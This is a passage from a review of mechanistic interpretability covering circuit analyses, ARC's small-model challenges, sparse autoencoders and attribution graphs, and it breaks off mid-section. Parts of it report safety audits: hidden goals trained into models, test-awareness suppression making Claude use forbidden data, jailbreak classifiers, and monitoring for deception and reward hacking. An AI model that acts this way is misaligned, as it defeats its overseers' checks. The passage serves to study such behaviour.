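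Another way to choose between explanations is to test their predictions, since two that fit the same prompts may predict different behavior on new ones. Gao and colleagues studied how a model predicts whether a list in Python code needs one closing bracket or two. In the circuit they found, an attention head averages a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. This average shrinks as the text gets longer, so the model should close a nested list with only one bracket if the list is long enough. The model made this error, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. The explanation predicted a failure that was absent from the examples used to find the circuit, which is much better evidence than a high score on those examples.

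### Whether scores or practical results should decide

Researchers also need to know whether one method is better than another, and *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability, compares them. The results supported attribution methods, which estimate how much each part of a model contributes to an output. The results also cast doubt on sparse autoencoders for isolating a variable the researcher has already specified, such as the country in the example about capitals. This agrees with Google DeepMind's experience that simpler methods work better when researchers know what they are looking for.

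Google DeepMind's team would judge ambitious work like any other interpretability research, by how much it helps with tasks rather than by its approximation error. The team argues that nobody knows how to interpret that error. It thinks perfect reconstruction would be fantastic but seems unrealistic, and that no one can say what a researcher could do with a dictionary that has half the error of the previous one. Testing on tasks can also show that an attractive idea is wrong. For example, the team expected classifiers built on sparse features to handle unfamiliar data better because people could interpret them, but the classifiers mostly did not.

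Buck Shlegeris, who co-wrote *Causal Scrubbing*, reached a similar position after working on a strict intrinsic measure. His group abandoned interpretability research within months because of the poor scores it gave. He later wrote that he did not expect anyone to produce very faithful explanations of models beyond toy size, and that people who work with a model's internals should test their techniques on practical tasks. Another commenter replied that causal scrubbing had confirmed some explanations of tiny models quite well.

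Performance on tasks can be a misleading measure of how much a method explains. Anthropic's researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested without needing to know how the model recognised tests. Conversely, suppose an auditor needs to explain nine-tenths of a behaviour to rule out a hidden motive. A method that improves from explaining a tenth to explaining half is still no use to the auditor, and a funder who looked only at its usefulness would cancel the research while it was succeeding. Gao adds that work on AI capabilities has progressed very rapidly although AGI is hard to define, and he expects interpretability researchers to find flaws in their measures and replace them as they go.

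The two positions overlap, because Google DeepMind's team accepts tasks that test understanding itself, such as finding a goal that other researchers have trained into a model or making a falsifiable prediction about the effect of an intervention. The prediction about long lists would qualify. The remaining disagreement is over whether better intrinsic scores count on their own.

Traction is progress towards the programme's own goal, which a complete explanation would achieve even if nobody had found a use for it. Better explanations therefore count as traction even without practical success, and practical success is evidence of traction only if it depended on knowing the mechanism. Researchers can get better at raising an explanation's score without understanding any more, so improved scores deserve much more weight when random networks cannot match them and the explanations also predict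 new cases.

### The criteria

An approach has traction on frontier models if its results are improving on the points listed here, for models that were close to the frontier when researchers studied them. It doesn't have to improve on every point at once, but its explanations must be faithful, because making an unfaithful explanation simpler or easier to produce doesn't make it better.

- Faithfulness: the model responds to interventions as the explanation implies, preferably under tests at least as strict as ablation to the average of all training text.
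- Completeness: the explanation reproduces a large share of the behaviour, with any loss converted into training compute where possible.
- Coverage: the method works on a large share of ordinary inputs and behaviours, including ones that researchers did not select for it.
- Simplicity: the explanation has few enough parts and connections for a person to follow.
- Prediction: the explanation correctly forecasts what the model will do on inputs that played no part in finding it.
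- Cost: the computing power and labour needed for each explanation stay affordable as models grow.
- Advantage: knowing the mechanism allows researchers to do something that simpler methods do worse or not at all.

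## Complete mechanisms in small models, and why they stay small

Researchers have come closest to meeting these criteria on models far below the frontier. The two standard examples are early explanations of how a tiny transformer does arithmetic and how GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, chooses between two names.

### Adding numbers on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and 512 neurons to add two whole numbers modulo 113. The answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 100 and 20 give 7.

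The network represents each number as an angle on a dial and adds numbers by adding their angles, so full turns make no difference. It uses five dials, each turning by a different amount per unit. On one of them, each unit is 14/113 of a full turn, or about 44.6 degrees. Ignoring full turns, 100 is at 140.2 degrees and 20 is at 172.0 degrees. These angles add up to 312.2 degrees, which is the angle for 7.

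The network stores an angle as a cosine and a sine, so it cannot simply add two angles together. Its attention and MLP layers combine them using the standard identities:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

Here a and b are the inputs and w is the angle per unit. The last step scores each possible answer c as cos(w(a + b − c)), which is 1 if c is correct and lower otherwise.

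With a single dial, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the right one. On the 44.6-degree dial, 15 lands only 3.2 degrees from 7 and scores 0.998, compared with 1 for 7. The other four dials turn by 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 and 52/113 of a circle per unit, and on the 35/113 dial 15 scores −0.99. If all five dials count equally, 7 gets a total of 5 and 15 gets about 1.4.

Nanda's group found this structure throughout the network. For example, 433 of the 512 neurons respond mainly to a single dial. The strongest evidence came from interventions on the network's output scores. Removing any one dial raised the error sharply, while removing everything except the five dials lowered it by 70 per cent, so the rest was noise. Replacing the scores with a weighted sum of the five cosines reduced the error on sums outside the training data to about a fifth of its original level.

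Knowing the mechanism also helped the group study grokking, in which networks like this one first memorise their training examples and only much later, quite suddenly, begin to get new sums right. The group tracked the five dials during training and found that the mechanism formed gradually, between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, while the error on new sums hardly changed. The sudden improvement came afterwards, as the network shed its memorised answers.

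This is close to a complete account of one network, but it may not hold for similar ones. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) showed that different training settings can produce a qualitatively different mechanism for the same task. Networks without attention also used every possible frequency, while transformers used far fewer. A researcher explaining another network that adds modulo 113 therefore has to find out which mechanism it learned.

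### Choosing between two names

GPT-2 small learned from ordinary text, so nobody designed its task to have a neat solution. At Redwood Research, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how it completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The task, called indirect object identification, has a simple recipe: find the names, discard the one that appears twice, and output the other. The group traced the recipe backwards from the output through 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which it sorted into seven classes. Run forwards, the circuit works like this:

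1. At "went", the word after the first "John", previous token heads record that the preceding word was "John".
2. At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend to the first "John" and write down its position. Induction heads get the same position by another route, by attending to "went", where the first step left its record.
3. At the final "to", S-inhibition heads (S is for subject) attend to the second "John". They pass on the name and the position of its first appearance, which steers the next heads away from "John".
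4. Name mover heads, also at "to", attend mainly to "Mary" as a result, and copy it to the output.
5. Negative name mover heads lower the score of the name they attend to. The group speculated that this keeps the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

The seventh class, backup name mover heads, takes over copying if a researcher disables the name movers.

On 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3 per cent of the time, with an average lead of 3.56 points. When the group froze every head outside the circuit at its average activity, the circuit kept 87 per cent of that lead. The averages came from sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, which made the test more lenient than if they had come from all training text.

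The group also tested completeness by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model. If the circuit contains everything the model uses, both should get worse by the same amount. They did when the group removed heads at random or one class at a time. But when the group searched for the most damaging combinations, it found some for which the circuit and the model differed by up to 3.09 points, or 87 per cent of the original lead. The model evidently had other ways to do the task. The high faithfulness score did not reveal this, and a reduced circuit without the backup and negative heads scored just as well.

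The explanation did lead to a successful prediction. If the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, repeating the other name too should cause errors. When the group added a sentence about Mary's good day between the trip to the store and John's gift, so that both names appeared twice, GPT-2 small ranked the wrong name higher 23 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. With an extra mention of John instead, the rate was 0.4 per cent. Wang and colleagues conceded that someone could have found these sentences without the circuit, and that they did not fully understand how the model processes them.

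### Models with a few hundred parameters

When both results were published, researchers could still hope that larger models would mostly need more of the same work. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies the theory of AI alignment, challenged that hope in January 2026. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of models with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. The largest model that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. ARC put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 parameters but failed.

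By ARC's unusual standard, an explanation must yield an estimate of the model's accuracy, deduced from the weights without running the model on examples. In practice, ARC tests whether this estimate is at least as accurate as one obtained by running the model on random inputs, using the same amount of computing power. ARC's test for full understanding is stricter. The total number of bits of surprising facts about the weights that the explanation relies on should be no more than the number of bits of selection that went into finding those weights during training.

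The simplest model has 10 parameters and takes two numbers as input. Its behaviour divides into six regions, which ARC checked one by one. ARC counted 14 bits for the signs and rough sizes of the weights, 4 for comparisons in four regions, and about 22 for two near-exact coincidences that make the model accurate. ARC judged that the total of 40 plausibly matched the selection needed to produce the model. The 32-parameter model, which takes three numbers, had too many regions for this approach alone, so ARC used approximate symmetries to shorten the analysis.

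The 432-parameter model reads ten numbers, one at a time, updating 16 neurons after each. It is right 95.3 per cent of the time. ARC worked out roughly what five of the neurons do. Several track the largest number so far, leaving out one particular item. This is useful because leaving out an item changes the maximum only if that item was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest number. ARC used this idea to build a 22-neuron model by hand, which was 99 per cent accurate. But most of the trained model's other 11 neurons have dense connections, and ARC could not match them to anything in its own design. ARC also had no way to deal with the approximation errors, which grew as it studied more complicated neurons.

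Readers have since made partial progress. In the comment *Okay, you successfully nerd-sniped me into interpreting the model :)*, one reader gave a formula that accounts for 99 per cent of the variation in four neurons, but had not looked at ten others. Another, Martin Keane, found that switching off almost any part of the model hurt its accuracy. Keane then described much of the model's behaviour, but the published work does not produce the estimate that ARC wants. ARC's Jacob Hilton was still presenting the collection as a challenge in August 2026. In *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Hilton (2026) calls such models "remarkably challenging to fully interpret".

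ARC has done better on networks that have not been trained. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes a method that never runs the network. It beat random testing on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, sometimes with less than a hundredth of the computation. But the method depends on the weights being random. Training creates patterns in a network's activity that the method does not track, so it does not solve the 432-parameter model.

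These results suggest that a model's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to explain. The network that adds modulo 113 has about 227,000 weights, some 500 times as many as the 432-parameter model that ARC could not fully explain. It was easier to explain because hundreds of its neurons do the same kind of computation at just five frequencies. In ARC's model, almost every neuron matters, and few seem to share a role. Part of the contrast comes from ARC's stricter standard, which required deducing the model's accuracy from its weights. Nanda's group did not attempt this for its network.

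ARC argues that fully understanding the small models is practically a prerequisite for fully understanding a language model, since language models can easily do these tasks. This is plausible but not certain. A small network has to fit its computation into few neurons, while a larger one has room for a tidier solution, as ARC's hand-built model shows. But a language model does far more than find the second-largest number, and a complete explanation would have to cover its untidy parts too.

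### Why complete accounts have not grown

Self-repair undermines the most basic test of what a part does, which is to disable it and see what changes. When Wang's group disabled all the name movers at once, the right name's lead over the wrong one fell by only 5 per cent, because backup heads took over. Before the intervention, four of these backups resembled name movers, two attended to both names equally, and two favoured the subject, so a researcher who studied only the intact model would have had little reason to group them together. The group suspected dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages redundancy. Finding every backup would mean disabling heads in combination, and 26 heads have about 67 million combinations.

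Heads also do different jobs in different contexts. Induction heads normally help to copy whatever followed an earlier occurrence of a word, but in the names circuit they mark a position. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a head in another small model, Pythia-160M, that earlier researchers had labelled a previous-token head. On 150 passages of general text, the head attended most to the previous token only 42 per cent of the time. The label may suit the prompts in the original study, but a complete account also has to explain what the head does the other 58 per cent of the time.

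These studies use a narrow range of prompts. Wang's group generated all its sentences from 15 templates. When the group tried sentences that repeated both names, the S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", which the original sentences did not contain. The circuit explained one sentence pattern, and even a small change to that pattern produced behaviour the circuit did not cover.

Wang's group did not try to explain the MLP layers. GPT-2 small could still do the task when the group removed any one MLP layer other than the first, but it failed when they removed all the later ones together. Those layers clearly contribute something, but the circuit doesn't show what. Nanda's group did explain an MLP layer, but its neurons lined up neatly with the five dials, and neurons in language models rarely line up with anything so simple.

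The number of parts that interact also grows. Haklay and colleagues list a published 64-head circuit in LLaMA-7B that tracks which box contains which object. It has only two and a half times as many heads as the names circuit, but the number of pairs that might interact rises from 325 to 2,016. In a first look at GPT-2 medium, the next model up, Wang's group found that some of the heads that directly affected the output attended to neither name. For ARC's models, the number of regions to check grows exponentially with depth.

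Nanda and colleagues wrote that their analysis took significant manual effort and that larger models would need automated methods. Wang's group skipped some checks on its duplicate token and induction heads for lack of time. Researchers have since traced circuits for single behaviours in much larger models, and have trained models whose weights are mostly zero to get smaller circuits, but neither approach gives a complete account of an ordinary language model.

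### What automated researchers could take over

Labour is the obstacle that AI could most directly remove. Software already finds many circuits automatically, and *MechRL* (2026) trained one system to find circuits for twelve behaviours. The system then found circuits for behaviours it wasn't trained on, without a new search for each one. Explaining what a circuit's parts do has been harder to automate.

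Haklay's group had an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1, a model from 2025, explain the parts of six published circuits. The agent proposed hypotheses about each part, ran experiments and revised its hypotheses, using about 14 tool calls per part. Its explanations were competitive with those of human experts, though they usually did not match perfectly. When asked about the names circuit without being allowed to run experiments, the model listed the heads by number and role, because it had memorised the answer from its training data. The group then scrambled the experimental results to test whether the agent was also using them. Performance fell substantially once the results were more than 70 per cent noise, so the agent was not relying on memory alone. However, a simpler system that received one batch of results and could not run its own experiments did about as well.

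Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, avoided the memory problem by using 84 little-known circuits whose workings follow from the programs used to build them. The best agents sorted 79 per cent of the parts correctly into five categories and identified 83 per cent of the tasks. Their written descriptions of individual parts were weaker, scoring at most 0.59 out of 1. The circuits averaged only about two parts each. The stronger models usually began with sensible hypotheses but went wrong when testing them, because their plans were incomplete, their code was faulty or they left questions unresolved. Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly explained 8 of 10 parts in a circuit for adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model.

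Stronger models have appeared since, so these scores probably understate what agents can now do. Better agents would also help with some of the other obstacles. Haklay's agent tested its hypotheses on new prompts, such as ones about companies instead of people or talking instead of giving. Researchers need this kind of variation to learn whether a finding holds beyond a narrow template. An agent can also check a head's label on thousands of texts instead of 15 templates, and it can disable far more combinations of heads than a person would have the patience to try, though still only a tiny fraction of those in a large model.

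If a model's behaviour depends on thousands of interacting parts, an agent may be able to describe them all correctly and still produce an explanation too long for anyone to follow. ARC would drop the requirement that people can follow explanations, and wants algorithms that find them and use them to predict a model's behaviour. It describes this approach as ambitious and mechanistic, but perhaps not as interpretability. In *Returning to ARC*, the organisation's executive director writes that language models increasingly automate ARC's technical work, but still puts the chance that good explanations are tractable to find at "less than 50-50".

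*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review from November, reports that agents gained no clear advantage from current interpretability tools such as activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. For the MLP layers in particular, an agent, like a person, needs units that are easier to interpret than neurons before it can explain how they fit together.

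## Sparse dictionaries trained on Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4

Sparse autoencoders might supply such units. Bricken's group tried one on a single-layer transformer in 2023, when nobody knew whether the method would work on a large model. In 2024, Anthropic tried it on Claude 3 Sonnet and OpenAI tried it on GPT-4, both production models.

### How an autoencoder decomposes an activation

An autoencoder has two parts. The encoder decides how active each feature is, and the decoder adds up the features' directions to rebuild the original activation. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used this version at Anthropic:

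fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

x̂ = c + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here x is the activation, x̂ is the reconstruction and fᵢ(x) is the activity of feature i. The encoder's weights for that feature are eᵢ, its direction in the dictionary is dᵢ, and bᵢ and c are learned constants. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, which leaves most features off. Training adjusts all of these to minimise the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

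The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, weighted by λ, penalizes activity to keep the description sparse.

Suppose an activation has only three numbers, (2.2, 1.2, 0.1), and the dictionary has four features: France, with direction (1, 0, 0), capital cities (0, 1, 0), cooking (0, 0, 1) and Korean text (−0.6, −0.8, 0). Let the encoder weights equal the directions, every bᵢ be −0.2 and c be zero. The features' activities are then:

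- France: 2.2 − 0.2 = 2.0
- Capital cities: 1.2 − 0.2 = 1.0
- Cooking: 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1, which becomes 0
- Korean text: −1.32 − 0.96 − 0.2 = −2.48, which becomes 0

The reconstruction is 2.0 × (1, 0, 0) + 1.0 × (0, 1, 0), or (2.0, 1.0, 0). It differs from the original by (0.2, 0.2, 0.1), a squared error of 0.09. If λ is 0.1, the penalty adds 0.1 × (2.0 + 1.0) = 0.30, for a total of 0.39. Both active features are slightly too weak. The penalty encourages such underestimates, which researchers call shrinkage.

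The autoencoder learns its features without a predefined list of concepts. After training, people or other language models label each feature by reading the texts that activate it.

### Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton's group trained three dictionaries, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations. About 65 per cent of the features in the largest dictionary were dead, meaning they never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens. That left about 12 million in use.

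Many features tracked abstract concepts. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, although the group had trained the autoencoder only on text. Another responded to errors in code, including division by zero and a misspelt variable name in three programming languages, but not to the same misspelling in an English sentence. In a random sample from the smallest dictionary, 82 per cent of features had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in an earlier layer, so the autoencoder had not simply relabelled individual neurons.

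The group then forced features to unusual values while the model ran. Claude described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge when the bridge feature was set to ten times its normal maximum. Forcing the code-error feature on made Claude produce an error message for correct code. Forcing it far below zero on faulty code made Claude give the output the code would have produced without the bug. Forcing on a feature for addition made Claude give 3 as the result of a function that multiplied 1 by 2.

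The group had labelled each feature by looking at what activated it, so these effects on behaviour were a real test of the labels. But ten times a feature's maximum is far outside its normal range, so the experiment is better evidence of what the direction can do than of what it usually does. The group also found it much easier to check that a concept was present when its feature was strongly active than that the feature was active whenever the concept was present.

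### GPT-4

Two weeks or so later, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, described a dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4. They trained it on 40 billion tokens, using the residual stream five-sixths of the way through the model. Their encoder keeps the k most active features and sets the rest to zero:

f(x) = TopK(W(x − c))

W contains the encoder's weights for all the features. Because k directly fixes the number of active features, training needs no penalty on activity and shrinkage disappears. With other changes to the training method, only 7 per cent of the features were dead.

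The group also measured how the error depends on k and on the number of features, n. For GPT-4 it fitted this formula:

L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

L is the share of the variance that the dictionary leaves unexplained. The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows, but the second does not depend on n. With 128 active features, the formula gives about 28 per cent unexplained for a dictionary of 1 million features, 23 per cent for 16 million, and never less than about 18 per cent for a dictionary of any size. That lower limit is an extrapolation, but the formula fitted the data substantially better with the second term than without it. The group suggested that activations might contain unstructured noise or other structure that sparse features do not capture. It also found that larger language models needed larger dictionaries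 to reach the same error.

When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at a single layer with the 16-million-feature dictionary's reconstruction, the model's loss rose to that of a model trained with 10 per cent of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The same replacement scored 98.2 per cent on loss recovered, a more flattering measure.

Many of the features were also hard to label. When the group looked at random activations instead of the strongest ones, a large fraction, especially in GPT-4, did not yet have a single clear meaning. Automatic scoring can hide this problem. One feature in earlier work responded to the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but the label "stop" still scored highly. This happened because the scoring method mostly rewarded a label for covering everything that activated the feature, and barely penalised it for also covering text that did not.

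### What the dictionaries leave out

Some of the activity that a dictionary fails to reconstruct is clearly meaningful rather than noise, so an incomplete dictionary can leave out concepts that matter. Claude 3 Sonnet could name all the London boroughs, and tens of streets in many of them, but in their largest dictionary Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60 per cent of the boroughs.

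Whether a concept had its own feature depended heavily on how common it was in the training text. A dictionary was more likely than not to include a concept once the concept's frequency reached slightly less than one divided by the number of live features, so a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with around a billion live features. The group thought it had probably fallen short of a full set of features by orders of magnitude, and that finding every feature in every layer with its current methods would take much more computing power than training Claude had.

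A concept without its own feature can still be present in the reconstruction. For example, features for "large city that is not a capital" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether small dictionaries lose information or just describe it more coarsely. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, they moved features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones, using GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. Some of the added features improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary had lacked that information. Others made it worse until the group removed similar existing features, because the old and new features both added the same information to the reconstruction.

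Larger dictionaries also divide concepts that smaller ones represent with a single feature, which researchers call feature splitting. A San Francisco feature in Claude's 1-million-feature dictionary became two features in the 4-million version and eleven in the 34-million version.

Concepts can also merge. In the three-number example, add a fifth feature, "capital of France", that points in the direction of (2, 1, 0). At an activity of 2.24, it could produce the same reconstruction on its own as the France and capital-city features together. The penalty would fall from 0.30 to 0.22, so training would favour the new feature even though it adds no information. Leask's group found many such compounds by training a second autoencoder on the directions in the first one's dictionary. A feature for Einstein, for example, broke down into scientist, Germany and famous person, among others. The group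 concluded that bigger dictionaries alone were unlikely to yield a unique list of basic concepts, and advised researchers to choose a size that suits the task.

Some of the error may not consist of missing features. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied dictionaries for the open models Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B. They could use a linear formula to predict about half of the error, and more than 90 per cent of the variation in the error's size, from the original activation. Large dictionaries mostly failed on the same tokens as small ones.

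In the middle layers, the half that the formula could not predict stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew, provided the number of active features did not change. When Engels and colleagues trained new autoencoders on each half, those trained on the unpredictable half reconstructed it less well and found less interpretable features. The unpredictable half still raised the model's loss in proportion to its size. These results are consistent with the floor in OpenAI's formula, although they come from much smaller models.

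Explained variance can also make a dictionary look far more complete than it is. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of four leading designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features. Features may be easier or harder to recover from real activations, but the 65 per cent for Claude 3 Sonnet cannot be read as the share of its concepts that the dictionaries captured.

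These gaps are serious for enumerative safety, which depends on having a full list of a model's features. Suppose an auditor searches a dictionary for a feature representing a plan to deceive the developers and finds nothing. The model may have no such concept, or the concept may be too rare for the dictionary to include, spread over several innocent-looking features, or part of the reconstruction error. A larger dictionary makes the search more thorough, but the auditor still cannot know when the search is complete.

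### Tests against simpler methods

An incomplete dictionary could still be the best available tool for a particular task, and the early evidence was encouraging. In a few cases, Templeton's group compared features with directions found by subtracting Claude's activations on one or a few examples from its activations on others. The features usually changed Claude's behaviour as intended, while the subtracted directions usually did not. The group cautioned that this applied only when there were very few examples.

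Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a larger test in March 2025. They trained classifiers to recognise harmful intent in users' prompts from Gemma 2 9B's activations. Some of the 4,046 training prompts contained jailbreaks, phrases designed to get round a model's refusals. Others only looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous instruction. They tested the classifiers on a further 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with different jailbreaks and different kinds of harmless requests that looked harmful. The group hoped classifiers using only a few features would rely less on accidental patterns in the training data, and so do best on these unfamiliar prompts.

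Instead, an ordinary linear probe, which can use every number in the activation, did better on the unfamiliar prompts. It scored 0.999, where 1 means ranking every harmful prompt above every harmless one. No single feature from the original dictionaries could fit even the training data. About 20 features together fit it and also worked on new prompts of the same kind, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap with the linear probe.

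Part of the problem was the reconstruction error. The group trained another linear probe on the original dictionaries' reconstructions instead of the real activations. It scored only 0.002 lower on familiar test prompts but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones, so the autoencoder had discarded information useful for detecting harmful intent. Smith and colleagues acknowledged that harmful intent might not be a combination of a few basic concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary would represent it poorly. They had also used autoencoder features to clean the data. One feature showed that only the harmless prompts contained questions, a pattern the linear probe might otherwise have relied on.

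Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found a similar result across many datasets. Autoencoder features sometimes beat standard methods on a single dataset, but adding them to a set of those methods did not consistently improve results. Simple methods could also find accidental patterns and badly labelled data. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers wrote that they "were initially tricked by promising results", which disappeared once they looked hard for a strong alternative.

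For steering, the best-known comparison is *AxBench* (2025), which tests how well different methods can make a model work a given concept into its answers. Autoencoders did worse than a set of simple methods. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, May 2026) partly rebutted this result. It used labelled examples to choose and name the features, and autoencoders then came close to the benchmark's reference for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small number of added weights. Some of the poor performance was therefore due to choosing the wrong features or labelling them incorrectly. But the original attraction of autoencoders was that they needed no labelled examples. Much of that advantage is lost here, because a researcher who already has such examples can also build a steering direction directly.

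In the Claude Sonnet 4.5 audit, Anthropic's researchers also suppressed autoencoder features related to being tested. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* highlights one labelled "Fake or suspicious content", whose activity on prompts that tempt the model to misbehave had increased during training. In one scenario, Claude normally refused to train a system on user data marked "Do Not Use". With the feature suppressed, it used the data while acknowledging that this broke the rules.

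The features clearly affected behaviour, but Google DeepMind pointed out that they did not beat the direction from a single pair of prompts. Anthropic also found that, without steering, the features' activity only weakly predicted which of 1,000 responses from an earlier version of the model would be misaligned. The effect of steering did not carry over to the next model that Anthropic tested in this way. Hua notes in *Tim Hua's Shortform* that steering Claude Opus 4.5 with both features and pairs of prompts made it mention less often that it was being tested, but hardly changed its rate of misbehaviour.

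### Finding what nobody was looking for

All these tests began with a known concept. In a 2025 auditing game, by contrast, Marks and colleagues fine-tuned a model to have a hidden goal and asked other researchers to discover it, without telling them what to look for. Autoencoder features helped those researchers find it.

The game was easier than a real audit because the investigators had a dataset that included some of the suspicious documents used to train the goal into the model. Google DeepMind therefore thought that some solutions amounted to an elaborate text search. Semantic search, which finds passages by meaning and needs no access to the model's activations, was a strong alternative. The result shows that features can lead investigators to a hidden goal, but it is weaker evidence that simpler methods would have failed.

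Other discoveries are harder to attribute to a text search. A search of autoencoder features revealed how models represent whether they recognise a person or place. The search did not take into account whether the model would decline to answer, yet the features turned out to affect that. Google DeepMind's team also cites a study in which autoencoders detected personal information better than other methods, except on entirely English data.

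Anthropic was still using autoencoders in 2026. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of notes on the company's audit of Claude Mythos Preview, the auditors trained one on activations about two-thirds of the way through the model. Its features included ones for security bypasses, strategic manipulation and guilt over wrongdoing. The companion notes in *Section 4b* describe an automated system that monitored samples of the model's behaviour during training, using features for deception, reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended) and awareness of being tested. This is routine work on a frontier model, and it does not require a complete dictionary.

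### From features to computation

Dictionaries cover far more than the circuits found in GPT-2 small. Within eight months, Anthropic's researchers went from extracting features from a one-layer model to extracting millions from a production model, and many of those had predictable effects on its behaviour. That is rapid progress in scale. But the dictionaries only partially catalogue what the model represents, and they do not explain how it computes anything.

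Templeton's group gave Claude 3 Sonnet the text "John says, 'I want to be alone right now.' John feels", which the model completes with "sad". The group switched off each active feature in turn and found that two mattered most, one for wanting to be alone and one for sadness. Claude had evidently begun to infer John's mood by the middle of the network. The features do not show how the earlier layers got from John's words to sadness, or how the later layers combined the two features into the answer. Google DeepMind makes the same distinction when it describes sparse autoencoders as "about representations not mechanisms".

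Going from features to circuits requires dictionaries at many layers and a way to measure the connections between features. Templeton et al. expected this to be difficult. Nothing in training confines a feature to one layer, so a dictionary for a single layer may capture only part of it. Attention heads may also share features in superposition. And because features overlap, the weights between them may include many accidental connections, which researchers would have to separate from those that contribute to the computation.

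## How attribution graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku were made

In *Circuit Tracing*, published in March 2025, Anthropic's researchers addressed both problems. They trained dictionaries that cover every MLP layer of a model and make the connections between features easy to calculate. They used these connections to build an attribution graph, a diagram that shows which features influenced other features and the output on a single prompt, and by how much.

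Anthropic researchers developed the attribution graph method on a small 18-layer research model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) then applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight production model that Anthropic had released five months earlier. The method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Most of the detailed accuracy measurements come from the 18-layer model, so they are only an indirect guide to how well the method works on Haiku.

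### Imitating the MLP layers

An ordinary transcoder imitates a single MLP layer. Models often strengthen the same information in layer after layer, so graphs built from ordinary transcoders contain long, repetitive chains. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", one path had seven steps that were all Copenhagen features. A feature in a cross-layer transcoder reads from the residual stream at one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later layer, so a single feature can replace the whole chain. Using a cross-layer transcoder cut the average path length in the Copenhagen graph from 3.7 steps to 2.3.

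The transcoder works as follows:

a(l) = JumpReLU(E(l) x(l))

ŷ(l) = D(1→l) a(1) + D(2→l) a(2) + … + D(l→l) a(l)

Here x(l) is the residual stream at layer l, a(l) lists the activities of the features that read there, and ŷ(l) imitates the real MLP output, y(l). E(l) holds the features' encoder weights, and D(k→l) holds the vectors that layer k's features write to layer l. JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves higher ones unchanged. Training adjusts all the layers together to minimise

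Σ ‖ŷ(l) − y(l)‖² + λ Σ tanh(c ‖dᵢ‖ aᵢ)

The two terms are a reconstruction error and a sparsity penalty, as in a sparse autoencoder. dᵢ is all of feature i's decoder vectors joined into one long vector, and λ and c are constants. Because tanh levels off at 1, a strongly active feature adds little more to the penalty than a moderately active one.

The largest dictionary for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with 88 active per token on average and a reconstruction error of about 11.5 per cent. Haiku's had 30 million features, with 235 active per token, but its error was 21.7 per cent. Larger dictionaries did better on both models, but they take a lot of computing. Ameisen's group estimated that a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on one H100 chip, and one with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter version about 3,844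 hours, which is 18 times the computing for a model 4.5 times the size.

### Building a copy that gives the same answer

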